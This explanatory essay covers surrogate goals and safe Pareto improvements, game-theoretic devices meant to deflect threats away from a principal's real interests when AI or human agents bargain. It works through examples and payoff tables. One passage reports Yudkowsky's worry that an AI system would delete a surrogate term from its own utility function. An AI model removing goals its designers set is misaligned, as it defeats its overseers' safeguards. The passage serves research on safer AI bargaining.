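# Why surrogate goals can still deflect threats when everyone knows the principal's original preferences

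## What is a surrogate goal, and why does common knowledge look like a problem for it?

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives to an agent acting on their behalf, so that anyone who wants to coerce the agent can threaten that goal instead of something the person values. People who make threats sometimes carry them out, which causes real damage, often to both sides. If the threat is against the surrogate goal, carrying it out doesn't harm the person behind the agent. The idea comes from research on how AI systems might bargain and fight with one another, but it rests on ordinary game theory and would apply equally to a human agent, such as a manager or lawyer.

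Common knowledge looks like a problem because decoys usually work by fooling someone, and a surrogate goal has to work on a threatener who may know it is a decoy.

### Alice, Bob and the hundred dollars

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob owns a business and has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice wants him out of the local market, so she threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about his business unless he withdraws. Bob is the principal, the person whose interests are at stake and who instructs the agent. Alice is the threatener.

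Alice doesn't want to run the ads for their own sake. She would rather keep her $100, and she makes the announcement only because it may get the agent to give in. If the agent gives in, she gets what she wants without spending anything. If it refuses and she follows through, she loses $100, Bob's business suffers, and he stays in the market. Neither of them wants this outcome, but it can happen because Alice may overestimate how readily the agent gives in, or the agent may wrongly think she is bluffing.

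Bob can prepare for this before Alice turns up. He tells his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as seriously as $100 of negative ads. Alice can now say, "Leave the market, or I burn $100 of my own money." Oesterheld and colleagues call the threat to run the ads the default threat and the threat to burn the money the surrogate threat. The surrogate goal is the agent's new goal of preventing the burning.

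In general, Alice wants some asset X and threatens an act Y that harms Bob. Bob picks another act, Z, and makes his agent care about preventing it. Z has to be harmless to Bob and cost Alice as much as Y would. Alice burning $100 of her own money meets both conditions. The costs must be equal so that Alice's own position is the same whichever threat she makes. Once the agent has refused, she gains nothing by burning the money, but she would also gain nothing by running the ads, which would cost her the same $100. Whatever makes her threat to run the ads believable, such as a reputation to keep up, can also make her threat to burn the money believable.

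Bob wants the agent to "care" about Z only in the sense that it responds to a threat of Z just as it would to a threat of Y. The goal should not affect the agent's behavior when there is no threat. Bob does not want an agent that fights the destruction of banknotes in general. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an agent that wastes resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn money to protest capitalism.

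The table sets out how the quarrel can end under each kind of threat.

| What happens | Alice threatened negative ads | Alice threatened to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in | Bob leaves the market; Alice spends nothing | Bob leaves the market; Alice spends nothing |
| The agent refuses and Alice backs down | Bob stays; Alice spends nothing | Bob stays; Alice spends nothing |
| The agent refuses and Alice follows through | Bob stays, but the ads hurt his business; Alice loses $100 | Bob stays, unharmed; Alice loses $100 |

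Only the bottom row differs, and only for Bob, who keeps his business even when Alice follows through. That is the scheme's whole benefit. Alice still loses something by following through, but the outcome hurts no one who would not have been hurt anyway.

The top row is the same in both columns, so the scheme does nothing to stop extortion from succeeding. If Bob's agent would have given up the market under the threat of the ads, it should also give it up when Alice threatens to burn her own banknotes, and Bob is then exactly as badly off as he would have been without the surrogate goal. His chance of losing the market stays the same, but he no longer risks the ads. He also does not need to work out how likely Alice is to threaten him or how strong her position is, as he would if he wanted to buy her off in advance with a fixed sum.

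### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, according to its page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann published the first post about them, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, in 2017 and coined the name. In his example, someone who fears death threats adds to her goals a strong aversion to the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, hoping that extortionists will threaten to make the sphere instead of to kill her. (Baumann calls the target Alice and the extortionist Bob, the reverse of the usage here.) He chose such a specific object because it would not turn up by itself, so the new aversion will not distract her from ordinary life.

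Baumann said from the start that surrogate goals address "one aspect of the threat problem only", the very bad outcome when someone carries out a threat. He doubted that people could deliberately change their own goals like this and thought AI systems were the more realistic case. But he suggested that one might see people's fury when someone burns a flag or a holy book as a surrogate goal that stands in for the success of the country or the religion. He called this debatable, and people presumably don't adopt such a goal consciously.

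Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered much the same device in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the website Arbital last edited in December 2017. He was worried about AI systems that contain a complete description of what people value, because such a description also identifies what people would hate most. An extortionist could use that against the system, and an accident, such as an error that reverses the sign of the system's goals, could make it pursue the worst outcome instead of the best. Yudkowsky considered a patch in which the system's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) has the form U = V + W, where V stands for the true human values and W makes the worst possible event the appearance of a certain string of characters on a piece of paper. Extortionists would then threaten to write that string. He thought the patch would fail because the system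 would have reason to delete W.

In these early versions, the same mind holds both the real goals and the surrogate goal. Baumann's frightened woman really does dread the sphere once she has changed herself. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) formalized a setup in which the people with the original interests choose instructions for representatives who play the game for them. They asked when changing the instructions is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves no party worse off than under the default instructions, however the representatives would have played. Bob and his agent fit this setup. Instructing the agent does not change Bob's own preferences, so he objects to burned money no more than he did before.

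The definition had loosened a little further by 2026, when the Center on Long-Term Risk distinguished in its research agenda between changing what an agent wants and changing only how it responds to threats. An agent with a surrogate goal in the strict sense dislikes the burning of money for its own sake. But Bob could get the same protection from an agent without that dislike, as long as it is as likely to concede to a threat to burn money as to an equally believable threat against his business.

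### What it means for everyone to know

It is easy to see how the scheme might work if Alice were mistaken about Bob. Baumann pointed out that extortionists act on what they believe about a target's goals, so someone who only pretended to dread the platinum sphere might draw threats towards it for a while. But the extortionists might see through the pretence and go back to death threats. It is harder to see how surrogate goals could work when there is no pretence and Bob's original preferences are what philosophers and economists call common knowledge.

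A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Everyone can know a fact without it being common knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), students arrive for a class, each knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Then one student tells the class that the instructor will be late. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know, and knows that they know she knows.

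The upper levels sometimes change what people do. The same entry gives the example of two diners at a barbecue who both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so each already knows that at least one of them is messy. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring, neither moves. At the second, both wipe their faces, because each has reasoned that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped her face at the first ring. Both already knew what the cook announced, but neither would have wiped her face if he hadn't announced it.

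Bob does not mind if Alice burns her money. If Alice doesn't know this, Bob can feign distress and hope she believes him. If she knows but Bob hasn't realised that she knows, he may keep pretending, but it won't work. Once his indifference is common knowledge, bluffing is pointless, so if a surrogate goal still helps Bob, it must do so without deceiving Alice about what he values.

### Three things Alice might know

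"Alice knows about the surrogate goal" could mean that she knows what Bob originally wanted, what goals his agent has now, or what the agent will do when she makes her demand. Much of the confusion about surrogate goals comes from treating these as the same thing.

Bob's original preferences are the easiest of these to discover. Anyone can guess that a businessman dislikes bad publicity and doesn't much mind if a stranger burns her own money. The agent's present goals are harder to discover because they depend on what Bob has told it. Alice would have to inspect the instructions or find some other reason to trust his account of them. Even if she knew the agent's goals, she might not know how it would respond to a threat. An agent might strongly dislike negative ads but have a firm policy of never giving in to threats. Conversely, the agent that the Center on Long-Term Risk describes could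 be indifferent to burned money and still give in to a threat to burn it, because Bob has set it up to respond that way.

It can be common knowledge that Bob does not mind the burning while Alice is still unsure whether the agent minds it. Her doubt can be common knowledge too. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) uses a model in which each side is unsure about the other and the degree of their uncertainty is common knowledge. It treats making a surrogate goal credible as a separate problem. Oesterheld and colleagues say the scheme has to be credible, meaning that Alice must trust the agent to care as much about preventing the burning as about preventing the ads. She can do so while knowing what Bob prefers. The defence of surrogate goals starts from this point, because the agent's response decides whether she gets the market.

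### The puzzle

Still, the case against the scheme is strong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300, that the ads would cost him $500 in lost business, and that Alice is certain to carry out any threat she makes. Bob then saves $200 by giving in when she threatens to run the ads. But if she threatens the burning, giving in costs him $300 and refusing costs him nothing, so he would want his agent to refuse.

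Alice can work this out as well as Bob can. If she expects a refusal, she can only lose $100 by threatening to burn money, so she will threaten him with the ads instead, as she would have done if he had never heard of surrogate goals. Bob can foresee this, so it is hard to see why he would give his agent the goal. And if he does, everyone can see that he would be better off removing it as soon as Alice threatens to burn money.

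Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a similar difficulty could arise inside the agent. A language model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat might be less inclined to give in, because it knows its user will not really be harmed. An agent acting faithfully for Bob seems to have every reason to refuse Alice's demand, whether or not she is bluffing.

They also use a comparison that makes the scheme look even stranger. To check that their agents had not simply started giving in to everything, they added a pointless threat to each test scenario, along the lines of "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas". They rightly count giving in to such a threat as always a mistake. But by Bob's original preferences, a threat to burn money is the same as the pizza threat, because carrying out either would cost Alice $100 and do nothing to him. His agent is nevertheless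 supposed to dismiss the pizzas and treat the burning as if it were an attack on his business.

Alice knows that Bob does not mind burned money, Bob knows that she knows, and so on, so neither can fool the other about it. It is therefore unclear why Alice would gain anything by threatening to burn money.

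## Why does a threat work when the principal is known not to mind it?

Alice can gain by threatening to burn money if Bob's agent gives in to that threat often enough. Whether Bob himself would mind the burning makes no difference to her, because the agent decides whether she gets what she is asking for. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Alice chooses a threat by the response she expects to it.
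2. The agent makes the response, not Bob.
3. Bob has committed the agent to answer a threat to burn $100 just as it would answer a threat to spend $100 on negative ads.
4. So Bob's original preferences affect Alice's choice only if they change her forecast of what the agent will do.

A commitment here is an arrangement that fixes how the agent will respond later, even if Bob would by then prefer another response. This removes the earlier reason for thinking the scheme was hopeless, which was that the agent would apparently refuse whenever Bob wanted it to.

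Alice's knowledge of Bob's preferences could still undermine the scheme. She might reason that because Bob doesn't mind the burning, he will find some way to stop his agent from paying to prevent it. But then the problem is her doubt that the agent will pay. If Bob could remove that doubt, the scheme would work even though she still knew his preferences.

### What each side stands to gain or lose

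Suppose that Alice demands $300 in cash instead of the market. Carrying out either threat would cost her $100, and the ads would cost Bob $1,000. The agent gives in with probability 0.4, and Alice always carries out a threat that it refuses. (These figures are invented.)

The agent usually risks $1,000 to save $300. It may suspect that Alice is bluffing, or it may refuse most demands so that Bob doesn't get a reputation as an easy target. The reason doesn't matter here, as long as the agent gives in four times in ten whichever threat Alice makes.

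Alice's expected gain is then the same from either threat:

0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60

Bob's expected loss depends heavily on which one she picks. If she threatens the ads, it is

0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $720

and if she threatens to burn her money, it is

0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $0 = $120.

The $600 he saves is the expected damage from the ads. The $120 that remains is what he expects to lose by paying up.

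In general, let *p* be the probability that the agent gives in, *D* the amount Alice demands, *c* the cost to her of carrying out the threat and *h* the harm to Bob if she does. Alice expects to gain *pD* − (1 − *p*)*c*, while Bob expects to lose *pD* + (1 − *p*)*h*. Only Bob's expected loss depends on *h*. Alice profits from a threat whenever *p* exceeds *c*/(*D* + *c*), which with these figures is 100/400, or 0.25. If the ads would cost Bob a million dollars and the agent still gave in only four times in ten, Alice would still expect to gain $60 from the threat.

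Harm is useful to the extortionist only because it raises *p*. People usually give in more readily when they have more to lose, so extortionists look for things their targets care about. Bob's arrangement leaves *p* unchanged and reduces *h* to zero.

This also explains why threatening to burn money differs from threatening to bake pineapple pizzas, although Bob is equally indifferent to both. The agent never gives in to the pizza threat, so *p* is zero, and Alice would lose $100 by making the threat and carrying it out.

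Alice also has to decide how much to demand, and the agent will presumably give in less often if she asks for more. Suppose it would pay $500 with probability 0.25. Demanding $500 would be worth $50 to her, so she does better to ask for $300. The agent has to respond to both threats in the same way whatever amount she demands, so that the surrogate goal gives her no reason to change her demand when she changes her threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls such a policy "concession-equivalent" and likewise requires it to hold for any demand.

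The sums assume that Alice gets nothing out of the harm itself. If the ads would also win her some of Bob's customers, worth $40 to her, then running them would cost her only $60. Threatening to run them would be worth 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $60 = $84, which is more than the $60 she expects from threatening to burn money, so she would threaten to run the ads. Someone who hates Bob and would enjoy watching his business suffer would also gain from the harm. A surrogate goal is a defence against people who threaten harm only as a means of getting something else.

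### What Alice needs to know

Alice needs to predict how the agent will respond, and she can do so well whether or not she knows what Bob originally wanted. The table compares three states of knowledge. In the middle row, she thinks there is an even chance that the commitment is real and expects the agent to refuse outright if it isn't, so she assigns a probability of 0.2 to the agent giving in to a threat to burn money. In every row, she expects the agent to give in to the threat of ads with probability 0.4, which makes that threat worth $60 to her.

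| What Alice knows and believes | Her forecast that the agent gives in to a threat to burn money | What that threat is worth to her | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows Bob doesn't mind the burning, and believes the commitment | 0.4 | $60 | $120 if she threatens to burn money |
| She knows Bob doesn't mind the burning, and doubts the commitment | 0.2 | −$20 | $720, because she threatens the ads |
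| She doesn't know what Bob minds, but believes the agent will treat both threats alike | 0.4 | $60 | $120 if she threatens to burn money |

The scheme fails only when she doubts the commitment. The top and bottom rows have the same figures, although in one of them Alice knows all about Bob and in the other she may imagine that he has a horror of burning banknotes. Her ignorance gains him nothing. (With exactly equal costs she has no reason to prefer either threat when she believes the commitment, so Bob may need to give her a small reason to choose the harmless one.)

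Even a little doubt about the commitment can make a threat to burn money profitable. If Alice is 90% sure of the commitment, she expects the agent to give in to that threat with probability 0.36, which makes it worth $44 to her. She would make it if it were her only option, but the threat involving the ads is worth $60, so she makes that one instead.

Bob is then no better or worse off than he would have been without the surrogate goal. Baumann made this point about the case where the target really has adopted a surrogate goal but the extortionist thinks it is a ruse. The target still cares about the original goal and responds to threats against it as before.

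Economists have studied a similar situation, in which people hire delegates to bargain for them and the other side may or may not see the contract. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives a simple example. A proposer can make a low offer, which gives her $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which gives her $1 and the responder $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains for himself will accept $1 rather than get nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

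Now the responder hires a delegate on a contract that pays her only if she rejects a low offer or accepts a high one. A proposer who can see the contract makes the high offer. She knows the responder would have settled for $1, but the delegate now decides whether to accept.

Hiding the contract changes the result. Koçkesen and Ok cite Katz's 1991 theorem that, if outsiders cannot observe the contract, the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with or without delegation. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.) Koçkesen and Ok themselves show that a hidden contract can still make a difference if the proposer can at least see that she is facing a delegate. She may ask why anyone would pay for one, and conclude that the delegate must have orders to hold out for more.

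That kind of inference doesn't help Bob. If Alice considered which secret orders would suit him best once she had threatened to burn her money, she would conclude that he would order his agent to refuse. The responder in the example loses nothing by actually giving his delegate the tough contract, because the proposer makes the high offer and the delegate accepts it. But if Alice threatens to burn money either way, Bob expects to lose $120 by actually giving his agent the surrogate goal and nothing by leaving it out. So it isn't enough for Alice to see that Bob has an agent. She needs to see the agent's instructions or have some other good evidence about how it will respond.

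### Why a surrogate goal is not a bluff

Bob could try to get the same result by announcing that his agent dreads money being burned, while secretly telling it to ignore any such threat. If Alice believed him, she would threaten to burn money, expecting to make $60. The agent would refuse, she would burn $100, and Bob would lose nothing, whereas he expects to lose $120 with a genuine surrogate goal.

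But if Alice saw through the bluff, she would threaten the ads and Bob's expected loss would be $720. On these figures, bluffing beats a genuine commitment only if she believes the bluff more than five times in six. The bluff would also become less believable with repeated use. Alice would learn little from one refusal, since an agent with a genuine surrogate goal refuses six times in ten. But such an agent would refuse ten times in a row less than once in a hundred, so after ten straight refusals she would have good reason to think that Bob had lied.

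A genuine surrogate goal requires no false belief. Alice can know both that Bob doesn't care about burned money and that his agent will respond as if he did. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, drew much the same distinction between deceiving someone about the facts, as when a buyer lies about his income, and tactics that people can use even when each knows everything about the other. In his example, a buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. He could lie about what it is worth to him, but a lie is hard to prove. Instead, he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

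After that, paying $17,000 would leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. Even if the seller knows that the house is still worth $20,000 to him, she will lose the sale if she holds out for more than $16,000. The buyer has changed what he will do without changing or hiding how much he values the house.

Bob's commitment is unusual, though, because it binds his agent to sometimes give in to a threat that he would refuse if he were answering for himself. Schelling's buyer, by contrast, binds himself so that he can pay less. Bob's commitment leaves Alice's $60 intact, so he isn't using it to take anything from her.

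Baumann remarked in 2017 that extortionists act on their beliefs about a target's goals. This applies to true beliefs as well as false ones, so it doesn't imply that the threatener has to be mistaken. Reading it that way can make surrogate goals sound more like bluffs than they are.

In Baumann's example, the person with the goals also answers the threat, so the extortionist predicts her response from what he believes about her goals. When Bob delegates, his agent answers the threat, so Alice predicts the response from what she believes about the agent's goals rather than Bob's.

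Baumann's model from 2019 fits this reading. He writes *X*ᵢ for the threatener's estimate of how vulnerable the original goal is to threats and *X*ₛ for her estimate of how vulnerable the surrogate goal is. *U* is the benefit she gets from threatening a goal with a given vulnerability, and E stands for an expected value. She threatens the surrogate goal only if

E[*U*(*X*ₛ)] > E[*U*(*X*ᵢ)].

Vulnerability, as Baumann uses the term, can include how much the threatener gives up to carry out the threat and how likely third parties are to punish it, as well as how much the target cares. The condition can hold even when the estimates are accurate, and it has no separate term for what the target thought of the substitute before adopting it. Alice's knowledge that Bob used to be indifferent to burned money therefore matters only if it lowers her estimate *X*ₛ.

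### Lawyers and water guns

Caspar Oesterheld has described an arrangement with human agents in which everyone knows what is going on. Two people have a dispute, and each sends a lawyer to settle it. Suppose the dispute could end in gunfire, and the clients have worked out a substitute version in which water guns replace real ones and a soaking counts as heavily as a bullet wound. They sign a contract that obliges each of them to pay their lawyer in proportion to how well the lawyer does in the substitute version, and nothing else.

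The lawyers may know that neither client cares about water guns, but they still have good reason to bargain in earnest because a soaking will reduce their pay. A client might even beg his lawyer never to give in, since the worst that can happen is that somebody gets wet, but the lawyer will do better to ignore him.

The lawyers only need to be paid as if the water mattered. They don't have to believe that it does, or fear it themselves. This is also why the ban on other payments is important. If a soaking would cost a lawyer $100 in fees and her client could promise her $200 for standing firm, she would stand firm, and the other side should expect her to.

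Oesterheld and Conitzer use a similar setup in their formal work. Two countries both want a desert with oil under it, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. The parliaments give the commissions public instructions that bind them as a contract would, and can reward them according to a substitute game in which a clash between unarmed leaders counts as badly as a war. Everyone knows the payoffs of the original dispute throughout. Showing that this helps requires the further assumption that the commissions, as skilled negotiators, would play the substitute game as they would have played the original, since the two have the same structure.

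Both of these arrangements require the two sides to agree, whereas Bob's only requires Alice to pick the threat that benefits her most. But in each case, negotiators respond to the incentives of the negotiator they face, even if those differ from the wishes of the person that negotiator represents. Schelling gives an example from car insurance. A private citizen trying to settle out of court can't threaten to sue as convincingly as an insurance company can, because the company has to maintain its reputation for future accidents. When the company takes over the claim, the other driver has to consider the company's reasons for suing.

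### When Alice can get to Bob

All this depends on the agent making the final decision. If it only made recommendations and Bob decided whether to pay, he would turn down any demand backed by a threat to burn money, whatever the agent recommended, and Alice would threaten the ads instead.

The same happens if the agent normally decides but Bob can overrule it when he feels strongly. He will feel strongly in exactly the cases that matter, when the agent is about to hand over real money to prevent something harmless. So he has to give up the power to step in once he has seen the threat, and Alice has to know that he has.

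Alice might also bypass the agent and write to Bob directly, saying she will run the ads unless he pays her $300 of his own money. The surrogate goal doesn't protect against this, because Bob does mind the ads and is responding to the threat himself.

However, the surrogate goal doesn't give Alice a new reason to threaten Bob directly. Suppose that Bob would give in to such a letter with probability 0.6. Then threatening him is worth 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $100 = $140 to Alice, compared with $60 for threatening the agent, so she would write to him whether or not the agent had a surrogate goal. If he would give in with probability 0.3, the letter is worth only $20, and she will threaten the agent instead. The surrogate goal doesn't change the $60, so it doesn't change which of them she threatens. Alice's ability to reach Bob limits how many threats the surrogate goal can deflect, but it doesn't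 make the surrogate goal backfire.

Bob can cover more threats by handing over more decisions. Schelling describes negotiators who benefit from having principals nobody can reach. For example, a buyer's board may authorize him to pay at most $16,000 and be unable to meet again for several months. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly asks whether someone could give an AI a surrogate goal, delegate to it fully, and so prove to the other side that the AI won't bargain more aggressively than it otherwise would have. The hope is that the other side could simply verify the change of goal, but the Center lists this as a question for research.

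Bob could instead keep the decision himself and, like Schelling's buyer, sign an enforceable bet to pay a third party $1,000 if Alice ever burns her money. The burning would then cost him as much as the ads, so he would have the same reasons to give in to either threat. But he would also lose $1,000 if he refused and she burned the money, so the bet would only replace one loss with another unless the third party paid him enough in advance for taking the risk. If he delegates to an agent that minds the burning on his behalf, he loses nothing when she burns the money.

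The bet has another weakness, which Schelling noticed in his own example. The seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, leaving the third party with nothing. Bob could make a similar offer himself. When Alice threatened to burn her money, he could tell the third party, "Take $50 and release me, or I'll pay Alice and you'll get nothing." The third party would probably take the $50. Bob would then refuse Alice's demand, and Alice, expecting this, would have threatened the ads in the first place.

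Schelling argues that most contractual commitments only move money from one person to another, so if everyone with an interest can join the negotiation, they can bargain the commitment away. An agent's contract can be bargained away in the same way. Koçkesen and Ok rule this out by assuming that the principal and the delegate cannot renegotiate once the game has started. Bob would have a motive to renegotiate, because every time the agent follows its instructions and gives in to a threat to burn money, he pays $300 to prevent something that would not have hurt him.

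## Will the agents bargain as they would have over the original threat?

The calculations so far assumed that Bob's agent would give in four times in ten whichever threat Alice made. If it gave in less often to the threat to burn money, the scheme would fail, and if it gave in more often, Bob would pay up in cases where he could have kept his money. Bob probably can't predict how often the agent will give in, since he may have hired it because it understands bargaining better than he does. But he only needs grounds for believing that it will treat the two threats alike.

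Oesterheld and Conitzer looked for such grounds in their 2022 paper. Each principal in their model instructs a representative and trusts it to play well. They assume that the representatives have no conflicting interests of their own. The default instruction is to play the original game as well as possible, but the principals can tell their representatives to use only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the principals do.

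### Comparing games without predicting them

Choosing between two games by estimating how each would turn out can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) give an example in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*. Suppose you can decide whether two friends play Chicken or receive $5 each. In Chicken, each player either dares or swerves. Each does best by daring while the other swerves, but if both dare, the result is disastrous. The game has several equilibria, so you can't say whether the friends would prefer the $5 without knowing which equilibrium they would reach, if any. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the problem of selecting an equilibrium "unsolved and probably unsolvable".

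A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) avoids the problem by comparing two games without a forecast of either. Let Γ be the original game and let *u* give the principals' payoffs for each outcome. Let Γˢ be a game that uses some or all of the same strategies, in which the representatives may act on different payoffs, *u*ˢ. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives would reach in the original game and Π(Γˢ) for the outcome they would reach in the new one. The principals may have no idea what either of these is. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, for every principal,

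*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

It is a strict SPI if, in addition, at least one principal has some chance of ending up better off.

Both sides of the inequality use *u*, the principals' original payoffs. The new payoffs *u*ˢ matter only because they guide the representatives. Burned money does Bob no harm under *u*, but his agent acts as if it did because it follows *u*ˢ.

Since the original payoffs and the instructions are both open to view in this model, an SPI can't owe its success to secrecy.

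### Replacing a war with a harmless clash

The main example in the 2022 paper is the dispute between Aliceland and Bobbesia over the desert. Each country decides whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to send its military or only its leader. The table gives the payoffs of this Demand Game, with Aliceland's first.

| Aliceland (rows), Bobbesia (columns) | Demand with military | Refrain with military | Demand with leader | Refrain with leader |
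|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand with military | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain with military | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand with leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain with leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries use their militaries to demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. A country that has its military ready but makes no demand gives up the desert and still defends its own territory. If only one country has an army ready, it invades the other, which explains the fives.

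A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy does better whatever the opponent does. For Aliceland, demanding with only a leader is strictly dominated by demanding with the military, since it gives −5, −5, 1 and 2 across the columns, while demanding with the military gives −3, 2, 5 and 5. Refraining with only a leader is strictly dominated too, and the same is true for Bobbesia. The commissions that decide for the two countries will therefore raise armies, which leaves the four cells at the top left. The outcome among these is hard to predict, because each country wants to demand while the other refrains.

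The parliaments can improve on this by forbidding the military strategies and making a clash between the two leaders count as a war, worth −3 to each side. The next table matches each outcome of the original game with its substitute.

| What the commissions would have done | Payoffs to the countries | What they do with leaders only | Payoffs the commissions act on | Payoffs to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
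| Both demand | −3, −3 | Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia refrains | 2, 0 | Aliceland demands, Bobbesia refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | Aliceland refrains, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, but the countries no longer risk a war. For example, the original game has an equilibrium in which each side demands the desert with probability 1/4. War breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country expects a payoff of 0.75. If the commissions played the substitute game the same way, each country would expect 1. But the parliaments don't need to expect the commissions to play this equilibrium or any other, since no row of the table leaves either country worse off.

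Each parliament has to make its new instructions conditional on the other's. If Aliceland sent its leader unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army and collect 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this problem with program equilibrium, an idea from earlier game theory. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's program as input and outputs an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

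The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Ordinary players defect. But suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If either player submits a different program, the other's program will defect, and the player who changed will get at most 2 instead of 3, so neither has a reason to change.

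In the desert example, each country's program plays the substitute game if the other side has submitted an identical program, and otherwise demands with the military. A country that submits anything else will face an army and can get at most 0, by refraining, which is no better than the substitute game, where it never gets less than 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that for any SPI, some program equilibrium produces its result, as long as default play already gives each principal at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to minimize its payoff.

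### The two assumptions

So far it has only been plausible that commissions which would have gone to war will send both leaders to demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer state links of this kind as outcome correspondences. Let Φ assign to each outcome of a game Γ a set of outcomes of another game Γ′. They write

Γ ~Φ Γ′ if Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

Whatever the representatives would do in the first game, they would do something from the matching set in the second. This claim may be true of some representatives and false of others.

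By their theorem, Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if some outcome correspondence holds between them that matches every outcome of Γ only with outcomes at least as good for every principal. This does little more than restate the definition of an SPI. The substantive claims are two assumptions about how representatives play.

1. Representatives never play strictly dominated strategies, and taking such a strategy out of a game doesn't change how they play it.
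2. If two games contain no strictly dominated strategies and have the same structure, representatives play them alike.

Two games have the same structure, or are isomorphic, if one can pair up their strategies so that each player's payoffs in one game equal their payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The multiplier and the constant may differ between players, so changing the units of one player's payoffs doesn't change a game's structure.

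The first assumption leaves only the four military outcomes of the Demand Game, and the second matches each of them with an outcome of the substitute game. The countries' payoffs are the same in each matched pair, except that they get 1, 1 instead of −3, −3 in the pair that includes war. So the substitute game is an SPI, and a strict one if there was any chance of war.

Game theorists rarely dispute the first assumption, but it holds only for representatives who play the game in the usual way, which in most games means that they cannot make further commitments, delegate again or play repeatedly. A prisoner who could bind himself to copy the other's choice might well cooperate, although cooperating is strictly dominated. This matters for threats because a threatener usually relies on a commitment to do something that will cost her money and gain her nothing. Anyone who applies the theory to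 Alice has to include her power to commit among the game's strategies from the start.

The second assumption must be stated carefully when two games can be matched in more than one way. For example, Rock–Paper–Scissors can be matched to itself by pairing rock with paper, paper with scissors, and scissors with rock. If that matching held, players who chose rock would also have to choose paper in the same game. The 2022 paper therefore assumes only that one of the possible matchings holds, and proves that if one matching is an improvement for everyone, all of them are. The 2025 paper makes a weaker assumption, that each player's strategy in the second game is one that some matching pairs with their strategy in the first.

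To show that the assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book with one page for every possible game structure. Given a game, the representative crosses out the strictly dominated strategies, finds the page that matches the structure of what remains and makes the recommended move. The two representatives may own different editions with conflicting recommendations, which could lead them to go to war over the desert in the original game. In the substitute game, they would turn to the same pages and come into conflict again, but without harm to anyone.

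### When only one side changes its instructions

In the Demand Game, both parliaments have to act, but Bob has to manage without Alice's help. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an SPI unilateral if only one player's representative gets new strategies or payoffs. The other players can instruct their representatives as usual, or choose for themselves after seeing what the first player has done.

Their example is the Complicated Temptation Game. Two players each own a robot that can work on Project 1 or Project 2. The robots work better on the same project, but their owners prefer different ones. They also share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can give in to the temptation to steal from it or refrain, and Robot 2 can control access tightly or leave it free. If Robot 1 steals while access is free, Player 1 gets 6 and Player 2 gets nothing. If it refrains while access is controlled, both get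 nothing. In the other two cases, the payoffs depend on which projects the robots choose. The table gives them as they stand in the 2021 draft, with Player 1's first. (For stealing under tight control, the published text gives Player 1 a payoff of 4 if both robots choose Project 1 and 2 if both choose Project 2.)

| Projects chosen | Robot 1 steals, Robot 2 controls access | Robot 1 refrains, Robot 2 leaves access free |
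|---|---|---|
| Both choose Project 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Robot 1 chooses Project 1, Robot 2 chooses Project 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Robot 1 chooses Project 2, Robot 2 chooses Project 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Both choose Project 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

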